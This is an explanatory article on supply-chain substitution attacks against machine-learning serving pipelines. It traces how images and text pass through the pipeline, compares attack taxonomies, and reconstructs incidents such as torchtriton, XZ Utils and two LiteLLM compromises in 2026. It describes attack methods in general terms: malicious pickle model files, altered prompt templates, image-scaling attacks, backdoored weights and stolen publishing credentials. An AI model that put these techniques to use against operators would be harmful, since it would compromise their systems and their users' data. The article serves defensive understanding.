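# Supply-chain sabotage of machine-learning pipelines through substituted software components

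## How a model-serving pipeline works and where its software comes from

A software supply chain is everything that goes into making and delivering a program, including its source code, the libraries it uses, the tools that build it and the channels that distribute it. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these parts before it reaches its users, and the normal distribution process then delivers the change to all of them. In one 2020 attack, more than 18,000 organizations installed a malicious update to software from SolarWinds.

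A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing on its own. To get answers from it, an operator needs a serving pipeline, the software that takes a user's request, prepares it, runs the model and returns an answer. Each replaceable piece of the pipeline is a component: a package, a function, a container image, a configuration file or a runtime extension. An attacker who substitutes a contaminated component that still appears to do its job can change the answers, use the hardware or copy the data without altering the model's training or weights.

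### One photograph, from upload to reply

One example of a model-serving pipeline is a service that names the main object in a photograph using MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In *On the Cost of Model-Serving Frameworks*, De Rosa, Bromberg and colleagues (2024) built a service of this kind to compare the speed of different serving software. A small web server received the picture, prepared it, passed it to the model and sent back a readable label. In the example used here, a user uploads a picture of a golden retriever, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high.

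| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A compressed JPEG file | 4,000 × 3,000 pixels with three color values each, from 0 to 255 (36 million numbers) |
| Resizing | The full-size pixel grid | 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) |
| Channel order | Color values in the order the decoder wrote them | Color values in the order red, green, blue |
| Scaling | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 | Fractions from −1 to 1, in a block of shape (1, 224, 224, 3) |
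| Model | The block of fractions | 1,000 scores, one per category |
| Conversion | 1,000 scores | 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Threshold | The highest probability and its category | A label, or "not sure" |
| Logging | The label, probability, time and model version | A line in the operator's records |
| Reply | The label and the user's open connection | A message on the user's screen |

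The first four steps are pre-processing, and they depend on conventions that differ from model to model. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a study of models on phones and other small devices, reports that MobileNet takes colors in the order red, green, blue, while VGG, an older network, takes them as blue, green, red. The service scales pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 by dividing each by 127.5 and subtracting 1, so a value of 200 becomes about 0.57. Another network, DenseNet, takes values from 0 to 1, so the same pixel becomes 0.78. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.imagenet_utils.preprocess_input*, the reference page for a standard preparation function, lists three such conventions. Both 0.57 and 0.78 are valid inputs, so a mix-up triggers no error message. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a washed-out photograph, because recognition still seems to work,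 but much less well.

Scaling produces a tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. The first number in its shape, 1, is how many pictures it holds.

After the model has run, post-processing turns its scores into an answer. It usually converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score *z* and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all 1,000 scores. (Some models do this conversion in their own last layer.) If the scores for golden retriever, Labrador and cocker spaniel are 14, 12 and 11, and the other 997 are zero, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent, with almost nothing for the rest. The user gets "golden retriever" if the threshold is 80 percent but "not sure" if it is 90 percent, even though the photograph, weights and scores are identical. The operator chooses this threshold, a single number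 stored in ordinary code or a settings file.

PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the manual for one of the main machine-learning frameworks, has example code that opens an image file and prints the image's category in about a dozen lines, nearly all of which call functions that somebody else wrote. Larger services split the work into separately installed parts. The example in NVIDIA's *Ensemble Models*, a manual page for the model server Triton (now called Dynamo-Triton), has three parts that users see as one model: one prepares the image, one classifies it and one marks out the objects in it. A configuration file names each part, selects its version and connects one part's output to the next part's input. The version setting in the example means "use the latest", so a newer version of the image preparer would take over without any change to the configuration.

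### The same path for text

A language model sits in a similar chain, with a prompt template and a tokenizer in place of image resizing and scaling. The template wraps the user's message in the operator's standing instructions and in markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

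The model again outputs a list of scores, this time one for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling step picks the next token, usually by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The server adds the new token to the text and runs the model again. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) divides this work into two phases. In "prefill", the server runs the whole prompt through the model and stores intermediate results in a cache. In "decode", it produces the reply one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. Our classifier runs its model once per photograph, whereas a reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 runs.

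At the end, the tokenizer converts the numbers back into text. Many services then apply an output filter to block or rewrite replies that break the operator's rules. The filter serves much the same purpose as the classifier's threshold.

Software for scheduling, memory and output handling sits between the web interface and the low-level graphics-processor libraries, as *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes. Developers can also extend the Triton server with their own components, such as tokenizers and business rules, according to AMD's *What is Triton Inference Server?*

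### Batching

Graphics processors do thousands of calculations in parallel, so running one photograph at a time leaves most of the hardware idle. Servers avoid this by processing requests in batches. As Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, the server collects requests from several users, runs the model once on all of them, then splits the output and returns each part to the right person. If eight people upload photographs at about the same time, the shape of the input changes from (1, 224, 224, 3) to (8, 224, 224, 3), and the model returns eight rows of 1,000 scores. The third row belongs to whoever sent the third photograph. The server has to match rows to users by position, since nothing in a row of scores identifies a user. Küchler and colleagues point out that batching therefore needs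 isolation, meaning that one person's request must not influence another person's result.

NVIDIA's *Batchers* describes how Triton groups requests into batches. Requests wait in a queue in order of arrival. When a copy of the model becomes free, Triton takes the waiting requests, up to a maximum number. The operator can also allow a short delay, 100 microseconds in the manual's example, so that more requests can join. Triton then sends the batch when it is full or the delay ends.

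Ramani and Tantawi give an equation that shows why this pays. The time for one run of a language model with *X* active requests is

*T*(*X*) = *α* + *Xδ*

where *α* is a fixed cost, which includes loading the weights from memory, and *δ* is the average work that each request adds. Divide by *X* and the cost per request is *α*/*X* + *δ*. The more requests share a run, the less each one pays of the fixed part. A fuller model built around this equation predicted the average gap between output tokens with an error of about 5 percent for one open language model and 8 percent for another, at light to moderate load.

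Language-model servers change the batch while replies are still being generated. Waiting for the longest reply to finish would delay the other requests, so servers use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and new ones join between tokens. According to *CoRun* (2026), even the assignment of tokens to slots in the batch can change at every step. The software may therefore have to match results to the right request hundreds of times for a single reply.

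### Where the software comes from

De Rosa and colleagues used a test machine running Ubuntu Linux, Python, TensorFlow, PyTorch, five serving frameworks and three packages used only to convert models between formats. The setup is modest, and this list includes only the software the researchers chose by name.

A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs, which are called its dependencies. Those packages have their own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of the first package. A package registry is a public store of packages, and the main one for Python is PyPI. A container image is a file that holds an application, its packages and most of the operating system, so that the same software runs on every server. A build and release system, often called CI/CD, automatically tests, packages and publishes software. The runtime is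 the software that executes the model's calculations on the hardware. One example is ONNX Runtime, which runs models stored in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks.

PyTorch resizes images with Pillow, a Python library for opening and editing images, while TensorFlow uses its own code and Caffe, an older framework, uses a library called OpenCV (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*). Suppose our classifier runs on PyTorch and handles images with torchvision, PyTorch's image package.

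Pillow's maintainers keep the source code in a public repository. When they release a version, a build and release system compiles it for each operating system, bundles in third-party code for reading JPEG files, and uploads the results to PyPI. The operator's developers write a list of the packages their service needs, including torchvision. The list may well leave out Pillow, but the installer fetches it anyway because torchvision depends on it. If nobody has fixed an exact version, the installer normally takes the newest compatible version.

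The operator's build system installs Pillow, a Python imaging library, while assembling a container image. *Adaptive Orchestration for Large-Scale Inference on Heterogeneous Accelerator Systems* (2025) describes a build system that converts the model into a form ready for serving, runs basic speed tests and compares the model's outputs with known answers. If these checks pass, the system packs everything into a container and tags it as ready. The image goes to a private store, and production servers download and start it. Python then loads Pillow, which handles incoming photographs in the same process and memory as the rest of the service.

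By the time a component's code runs in the serving pipeline, it has passed through a public repository, two build systems, a registry and an image store, and quite possibly nobody at the operator has read any of it. An attacker can tamper with it at several of these handovers, for instance by taking over a maintainer's account. Operators also replace components for ordinary engineering reasons. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) compares three sets of tools that all turn JPEG files into tensors, and an operator might reasonably switch between them just for speed.

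### Training and serving

Training produces the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. The result depends on the data and on settings such as the size of each adjustment. De Rosa and colleagues mention that image networks can take several days to train on multiple graphics processors. Serving reads the weights but does not change them. Someone can therefore tamper with the serving pipeline without altering the weights file, and a check of that file would not detect the tampering.

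Training and serving nevertheless share a lot of software. Both use Python, a framework such as PyTorch, the libraries that drive the graphics processor, and code for decoding and resizing images or splitting text into tokens. Serving must prepare inputs almost exactly as training did, or the model won't work properly. Qiu and colleagues found that this often caused trouble, because app developers had to write new code that copied the training preparation exactly and had no easy way to check it. PyTorch's developers ship the right preparation steps with each set of weights and warn that the steps can differ even between versions of the same model. A contaminated image library could reach both stages if both install it. Only serving uses the web server, the batching code and the output filter.

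*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline with retraining as an optional last phase. An operator who retrains on logged requests and answers would feed any corruption in those logs into the next model.

### What there is to protect

Xiong and colleagues sort attacks on machine-learning systems by the usual three aims of computer security: integrity, availability and confidentiality. In a serving pipeline, these aims apply to five assets.

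- Correct answers. An answer has to be right, and it has to reach the person who asked.
- Computing time. Serving hardware is expensive, and operators rent or buy more of it as demand grows. A system that adds servers whenever replies slow down would also add them if someone else's program were causing the slowdown.
- Training data, which can include private records or material that cost a great deal to collect. It matters most on machines that train models, though a serving machine may have access to the same storage. Xiong and colleagues count the trained weights as sensitive too.
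- Users' data: the photographs and messages that people send, the replies they get, and the logs that keep copies of both.
- Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the service fetch its weights, write to its database or publish a new version of itself. A stolen credential may open systems that have nothing to do with the model.

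## What counts as substituting a component

Suppose someone replaces Pillow, the library that resizes photographs in our classifier, with a copy that also alters a few of them. The service still starts, the resized pictures still measure 224 by 224 pixels, and users still get labels. This is a substitution, because it meets four conditions:

1. The operator expects a legitimate component.
2. Another version takes that component's place.
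3. The new version keeps the interface, meaning that it accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, so the pipeline still runs.
4. Whoever made the change did it deliberately and did not tell the operator.

Without the first condition, the definition would cover any harmful program on the operator's machines, including one that no part of the pipeline ever calls. The second excludes attacks on software that is exactly what the operator installed, such as sending it an input that exploits a flaw. The third excludes substitutes that simply stop the service from working. For example, a copy of Pillow that crashed at startup would take the service down, and the operator would notice within minutes. Without the fourth, every upgrade and every honest mistake by a maintainer would count.

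Keeping the interface is a weak requirement. A component can return pixel values on the wrong scale and still fit.

The attacker may also be the component's rightful owner. *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an entry in a public catalog of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes someone who publishes a legitimate component, waits until people have adopted it and then releases a malicious update. MITRE notes that people tend to examine a dependency most closely when they first consider using it. The update counts as a substitution even though the name and account stay the same, because the operator expected another legitimate release and got something else. A new package that was malicious from the start is not a substitution, since it replaces nothing, though it can do the same damage once installed.

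### Forms of substitution

The simplest substitution replaces a whole package. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, using the name of a real dependency that PyTorch kept in its own index for nightly test builds. The installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*).

An attacker can also add a single entry to a trusted package's list of dependencies. The installer then fetches the attacker's package along with the others. The added package doesn't replace an earlier one, so the substituted component is the parent package, whose original dependency list has been replaced with the altered one.

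Python lets running code overwrite functions that belong to other packages. Developers sometimes do this for good reasons, for example to fix a bug without waiting for a new release. An attacker's code can overwrite Pillow's resizing function in the same way, and every later call then runs the replacement. Pillow's files on disk don't change, so comparing them with the official release would not reveal the replacement.

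Some substitutions need no new program code. One edit to a settings file can raise our classifier's threshold and so change the answers users get. MITRE's full *ATLAS* catalog (2026) gained an entry for language models on July 31, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", which covers changes to prompt templates, the markers between speakers and tokenizer settings. GGUF, a file format for language models, can store all of these in the same file as the weights, so an attacker can insert standing instructions without changing the weights.

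Runtimes accept extensions too. ONNX Runtime lets developers register their own code for operations that the standard set lacks, and the Keras framework has "Lambda layers" that store small custom functions inside a model. An attacker who replaces the developer's extension with a contaminated one can run code in the middle of the model's calculation.

These forms mostly rely on features that work as designed. For example, MITRE notes that unsafe model packages can change a model's output through functions the runtime intentionally supports, without exploiting a software flaw.

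### Poisoning, backdoors and other neighbors

Several other problems produce similar symptoms.

| Problem | What changes | When | Why it is not a substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A component of the pipeline | Before installation, at loading or while the service runs | (meets all four conditions) |
| Data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Before or during training | The software is genuine |
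| Backdoor in the weights | The model's numbers | During training, or later by editing the file | The software around the model is genuine |
| Adversarial input | A single request | At the moment of use | The software and the weights are genuine |
| Ordinary bug | A component | When a developer writes or updates it | Nobody intended harm |
| Intrusion into an exposed server | Who controls the machine, and what else runs on it | While the server is online | The intruder need not replace anything |

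Poisoning a small share of the data can have large effects. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Malicious samples at a rate of 8 percent changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. A backdoor has a narrower effect, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. In Smith and Ingram's example, a road-sign model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow square on it. Their example of an adversarial input is a photograph of a school bus with faint noise added, which a model labels "ostrich". Bugs can be just as harmful as any of these, and accidental mistakes in pre-processing are common.

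A wrong label on its own therefore reveals little about the cause. The access an attack requires is a better guide. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of deliberate attack. In seven of them, including poisoning and adversarial inputs, the attacker does not break the usual rules of access and only submits data as any user could. Someone who substitutes a component must be able to write to something that the operator runs or downloads. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers with such access will often find it more practical to tamper with the system directly than to compute an adversarial input. That seems right, but such access is hard to get, and an attacker can upload a doctored photograph without it.

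### Three hard cases

An image-scaling attack looks like tampering with the resizer, but the resizer is honest. The attacker starts with a harmless picture *S* and a target picture *T* that already has the model's input size. The aim is to find the smallest change *Δ* that makes *S* shrink into *T*:

minimize ‖*Δ*‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + *Δ*) − *T*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The first part is the sum of the squared changes to the picture. The second requires every value in the shrunken picture to be within *ε* of the target. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255.

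The attack is possible because many resizers discard most of the picture. Our photograph of a retriever has 12 million pixels and the model's input has 50,176, so a resizer that reads one original pixel for each output pixel uses only about 0.4 percent of the photograph. The attacker changes only those pixels, so a person sees the original picture while the model receives a different one. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack does not depend on the model and would work even on one immune to adversarial inputs. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the output size, and can work these out by sending queries.

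The resizer has not been replaced, so this is not a substitution. Checking where the library came from would therefore not help. The operator needs a better method, such as area scaling, which gives every pixel equal weight. If someone secretly replaced area scaling with a method that skips pixels, that would be a substitution, and any doctored photographs sent afterwards would be adversarial inputs.

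The same trick can hide poisoned training data. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and used a black square in one corner as a backdoor trigger. When they changed 5 percent of the training pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time. Hiding the square with an image-scaling attack, so that it appeared only after the picture was shrunk, did not lower the success rate, and two detection methods failed to detect it.

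Later detectors did better. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, the best methods caught 99 to 100 percent of attacks that changed the whole image. For small local changes, a method that looks for the regular spacing of altered pixels caught 90 percent, and methods that examine the pixels directly caught at least 75 percent. The spacing method failed against attackers who adapted to it, but direct examination remained effective, so the researchers recommend using both.

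A model file that replaces functions as it loads is harder to classify. Pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, can run code when a program opens the file. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public store of models, in early 2024, and such files were still turning up a year later, according to Smith and Ingram. Code that overwrites the server's output function counts as a substitution, as in one version of an attack called Sleepy Pickle, while code that changes only the weights plants a backdoor instead. MITRE also describes a case in between, in which an attacker adds pre-processing or post-processing operations to the model's own structure. The trained weights can stay the same while the calculation changes. These operations are effectively software stored in the model file, so they count as a substitution when the altered file replaces one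 that the operator expected.

The third case is a 2021 attack on Kubeflow, a platform for running machine-learning jobs. Intruders started genuine container images and used them to mine cryptocurrency. This was an intrusion, because they replaced nothing the operators relied on. Checking the images' origin would have confirmed that they were authentic. It would have been a substitution if the intruders had overwritten an image in the operators' own store, so that the build system or the servers fetched the altered copy under the usual name.

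### The two meanings of mining

A cryptocurrency-mining component uses the victim's processors to do the large numbers of calculations that earn digital money. MITRE distinguishes this kind of hijacking from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker wants to run up the victim's bill and gains no computing power.

Data mining means searching a large collection for useful patterns or examples. In a training pipeline, a data-mining step may select which photographs the model will learn from, and a substituted version of that step can bias the model without inventing any data. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 photographs of golden retrievers, 2,000 of which show snow. If the substituted step passes on all 8,000 photographs without snow but only 100 with it, the share showing snow falls from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent, and the retrained model will probably get worse at recognizing retrievers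 in snow.

Every picture in the selection is real and correctly labeled, so an inspector checking them one by one would find no fault. Comparing the selection with the full pool would show the gap. The method is a substitution and the result is data poisoning, which MITRE describes as including removing samples and manipulating how an organization collects data. A changed component can also change the weights this way, but its effect is limited because a selection step can choose only from what the pool contains.

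### How the official lists classify the threat

Early classifications did not clearly cover libraries that someone had deliberately contaminated. In the 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues, the entry for supply-chain attacks describes tampering with a model during download, and the entry for software dependencies describes attackers exploiting flaws in those dependencies.

MITRE sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and treats "AI Supply Chain Compromise" as a way of getting into a system. The entry has six parts: hardware, software, data, models, container registries and the tools that AI agents use. MITRE rates attacks through hardware as "feasible", those through container registries as "demonstrated", and the other four as "realized", meaning that real attackers have used them. MITRE's *AI Software*, which sets out the software part separately, names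 frameworks, the engines that run models, configuration files and chains of dependencies.

One substitution can fall under several of MITRE's entries. For example, an altered prompt template may count as a supply-chain compromise because of how it arrived, an "unsafe AI artifact" because of how it runs, and modified prompt construction because of what changed. MITRE files that last entry under "Manipulate AI Model", even though the weights stay the same.

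OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, defines supply-chain risk much more broadly. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in its top ten risks for language-model applications, includes outdated packages, unclear licenses and changes to a supplier's privacy terms, none of which requires an attacker. Only the first of the entry's thirteen scenarios, which mentions the PyTorch incident, centers on a software library. Most of the others concern models, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) and data. OWASP acknowledges that the entry overlaps with its separate entry on data and model poisoning.

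OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications on August 3 and linked the risks to the MITRE and NIST classifications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain fourth, down from third in 2025, and poisoning is still a separate entry. According to *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), the 2025 revision of OWASP's top ten for software applications in general widened an entry on vulnerable components to cover the whole supply chain.

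*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by the kind of AI they target. In the OECD's summary, predictive systems face evasion (adversarial inputs), poisoning and privacy attacks, while supply-chain attacks appear in the part on generative AI. Slides by Vassilev also list supply-chain attacks among the generative-AI updates in the 2025 edition.

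These schemes differ in whether they cover the contaminated copy of Pillow. MITRE's software entry does, as does OWASP's general list, but OWASP's language-model list does not apply to a photo classifier. NIST's scheme puts the matching category under generative AI, whereas the classifier is predictive AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber-security agency, links its supply-chain guidance as a whole to MITRE's entry, but links the individual risks to NIST's terms only "where applicable".

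## How a changed component gets installed

An attacker can get a contaminated Pillow into our photo classifier without breaking into the operator's machines. A change made anywhere between Pillow's public repository and the operator's servers reaches the classifier through the normal installation process.

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, slides for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues label eight points of attack in the software supply chain A to H. Three concern the source code: submitting an unauthorized change (A), compromising the source repository (B) and building from modified source (C). The others are using a compromised dependency (D), compromising the build process (E), uploading a modified package (F), compromising the registry (G) and using the compromised package (H). A second version of the diagram covers trained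 models, with "train" in place of "build" and a model hub in place of the registry. Researchers have studied contaminated training data extensively, but Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that real attacks already target much more of the supply chain.

The letters show where a change enters, but not how hard that point is to reach. The table orders the routes roughly by the access they require, from least to most.

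| Route | Points on the diagram | What the attacker must hold | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a lookalike package | H | A free registry account | The developer who installs it, the registry, firms that scan new uploads |
| Contribute code to a dependency | A, D | The maintainers' trust | Other maintainers and anyone who reads the code |
| Steal a publishing credential | F | One password, key or token | Maintainers who see a release they did not make |
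| Compromise the build system | B, C, E | Permission to change what the build runs | Anyone who checks the build records or compares the package with its source |
| Act as an insider | Depends on the job | Employment and the access that comes with it | Colleagues |
| Write to the victim's own registry or cluster | Past the end of the diagram | Write access inside the operator's systems | The operator alone |

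### What each route involves

Almost anyone can publish a lookalike package, because PyPI accounts are open to all. The attacker then waits for a mistake, such as a mistyped name or an installer that looks in the wrong index first, as happened with torchtriton. This counts as a substitution if the developer wanted a particular package and got the lookalike instead. This route is limited because each victim has to make the mistake separately, and a package with no history tends to look suspicious to anyone who checks.

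Contributing harmful code to a project takes more patience. The best-known example is XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. Few of the thousands of people who can read public code check it for harmful changes. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was also only in the release files, not in the public repository.

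An attacker with a stolen publishing credential doesn't need those two years. They can upload a file under the project's real name, and the registry has no obvious reason to refuse it. The source code is unchanged, so reviewers can't find the tampering by reading it. Such credentials turn up on laptops, in build systems and in old configuration files, and secrets of all kinds leak by accident. In March 2026, for example, a bug in LiteLLM, a package described below, could copy users' API keys into logs in plain text (LiteLLM, 2026). Trusted publishing reduces the risk by giving the build system a permission that soon expires, instead of a long-lived password that could be stolen.

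An attacker who controls a project's build system can have it build the contaminated package as well as upload it, so the package arrives with the right name, the right account and often a valid signature. An attacker used this route against Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, in December 2024. Build records may show what happened if someone reads them and the attacker cannot delete them. An attack on PyPI itself (point G) would reach far more software, but none of the cases below involved one.

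An insider already has access that an outsider would have to steal. An engineer working for our classifier's operator could change the image preparation code, the threshold or the container image as part of their normal work. The main check is review by colleagues, and its value depends on whether the insider can skip it.

The last route requires write access to the operator's private image store or to its cluster, the group of machines that run the containers. An attacker who overwrites the classifier's image there reaches only one victim, but only the operator can notice and report the change, because registry staff, outside researchers and other users never see the altered copy.

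Even the people in the right-hand column of the table may see few signs of a substitution, because the substitute keeps the original's interface. For example, an unintentional bug in two LiteLLM versions broke prompt caching for some customers for six days in July 2026. Prompt caching saves money by reusing work on repeated text. Every request still succeeded and every reply was correct. According to LiteLLM, the only symptoms were a lower rate of reuse and daily bills two to three times as high for the affected teams.

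### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to language models from many companies through one interface. Organizations often run it as a gateway, a server that all their requests pass through, so it tends to hold the API keys for several paid services.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool from the security company Aqua that scans programs for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically before each release. LiteLLM and most other open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, and GitHub users run Trivy from a repository there. On March 19, attackers moved the version labels in that repository to point to a malicious release that collected credentials. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the later attack to this change. Specifying a version label would not have protected projects that ran Trivy from this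 repository, because the label stayed the same while the code behind it changed. They would have needed to specify a fingerprint of the contents.

Researchers attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said it had also attacked KICS, another security scanner, and had spread across five software ecosystems. He saw a pattern in the targets, which run in places likely to contain valuable secrets.

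LiteLLM's build system was such a place. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that together gave the attackers what they needed. (Dholakia is the company's chief executive and Jaff its chief technology officer.)

- All steps of the build shared one environment, so a scanner could see secrets meant for the publishing step.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two container registries were permanent, and they sat in environment variables, which are settings that any program in the same environment can read.
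- The build did not fix the version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one.

As the two executives understand it, the contaminated scanner ran during a routine security check and read the publishing credentials. The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's build system, uploading version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The public source code stayed clean. In the diagram, this attack corresponds to a compromised dependency (D) that led to the upload of a modified package (F).

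In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, the attackers hid their code in the file that runs the gateway server, and the code ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a second copy that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

That addition probably shortened the attack. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk calls this an unintended side effect. A user named McMahon, whose computer froze, traced the problem to the new package and published his findings, and the news spread through programming forums within the hour. PyPI quarantined both versions after they had been available for about 40 minutes, and the maintainers worked with PyPI to delete them by 16:00 UTC.

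BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the researcher Adnan Khan saw two messages on TeamPCP's Telegram channel that morning. One announced another large supply-chain attack, and the other hinted at a project with more than 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, worked out that the target was LiteLLM and connected its build system to the Trivy breach.

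Whether an organization received the malicious code depended mostly on how it had specified LiteLLM. During those 40 minutes, installing from a dependency list that contained only the name `litellm` brought in a malicious version. A list that pinned `litellm==1.82.6` brought in exactly that version, which the attackers had not changed. Changing it would have been hard because PyPI does not let a publisher replace an existing file.

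LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) applies the same reasoning to particular groups. Users of the official Docker image were not affected, because that image fixes the versions of its dependencies and did not use the contaminated packages. People who had installed LiteLLM from its source code were also unaffected. But someone who had never heard of LiteLLM could still receive it as a transitive dependency of, say, an AI agent framework. The notice asks anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check, a window much longer than 40 minutes, presumably out of caution.

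The maintainers believe there is a link to Trivy but do not present it as established fact. Their first notice suggested that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while three days later they referred to credentials in the build environment. These explanations are compatible because an upload credential belongs to an account. The maintainers hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response team, to confirm the source. They also checked for earlier tampering by comparing 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images with the source code, and found them clean. Veria Labs, an outside firm, reviewed the result.

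### LiteLLM, October 2026

Seven months later, a different chain of events produced version 1.107.0. The maintainers' early updates contained mistakes, so reports from October 21 and 22 are unreliable about where the credentials came from. For instance, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) repeats the maintainers' suspicion that the attacker exploited a recently patched flaw and found tokens in log files. The final account, Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), begins with a leaked key. The timeline below follows their account as quoted and summarized in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

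| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | A configuration file containing a master key goes into a public repository |
| October 10 | The attacker uses the key and obtains a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner |
| October 10, 22:11 | The attacker runs jobs in LiteLLM's build system that collect the tokens of two engineers |
| October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection on the code and redirects the release to a lookalike repository |
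| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Contaminated container images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The last container labels on Docker Hub are gone or point to clean images |

The master key gave access to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, which the company uses to run AI agents. The maintainers noticed the leak quickly, overwrote the file and put the exposed keys on a list to revoke. They did not revoke this one, and it still worked 136 days later.

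The agents on the platform needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Proposing a change requires very little permission, but this token belonged to the organization's owner, and nobody had limited what it could do. It gave the attacker full control of every repository in the organization. The attacker created temporary branches (separate working copies of the code) and ran jobs there that stole the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The jobs ran eleven days before the malicious release, and the attacker deleted the records within minutes. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, reports that the security firm Socket found traces of these jobs.

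On October 21 the attacker changed the most important setting, the repository from which the release system took its code. LiteLLM's code is in "BerriAI/litellm", and the attacker's copy was in "Berri-AI/litellm", which has an extra hyphen.

A release normally took two steps. An authorized engineer started it, and a special account that worked only from one device in the company's office approved it. Earlier that week, the maintainers had relaxed the rule to deliver bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. In LiteLLM's words, the company's own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. On the diagram, this is control of the repository (B) followed by a build from modified source (C).

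The official source code tagged 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report. A user who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

### Why the safeguards added after March did not stop it

After March, the maintainers had separated testing, security scans and publishing, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, pinned their build tools to specific versions and begun to sign container images. They had also deleted about 6,000 old branches. IT-Administrator adds that releases went through a private repository and that nobody could reassign a container's existing version label.

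Most of this assumed an attacker outside the release system who wanted its credentials. Dholakia and Jaff listed what signing was supposed to guard against: malicious releases made with stolen PyPI or container-registry credentials, altered files in a registry, and labels changed after publication. In October the attacker instead made the genuine release system publish different code, using the system's own short-lived credentials and signature. Deleting old branches did not help either, since an attacker with the owner's token could create new ones.

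Branch protection, the rule that prevents direct changes to important code, failed for a similar reason. GitHub lets an organization's owner override it, and the attacker had the owner's token.

The device in the office is the safeguard most likely to have helped. Under the old rule, two stolen tokens would not have been enough to approve a release. However, someone with the owner's powers might have been able to change that rule, just as the attacker overrode branch protection. Changing it would at least have taken an extra step and might have left another trace.

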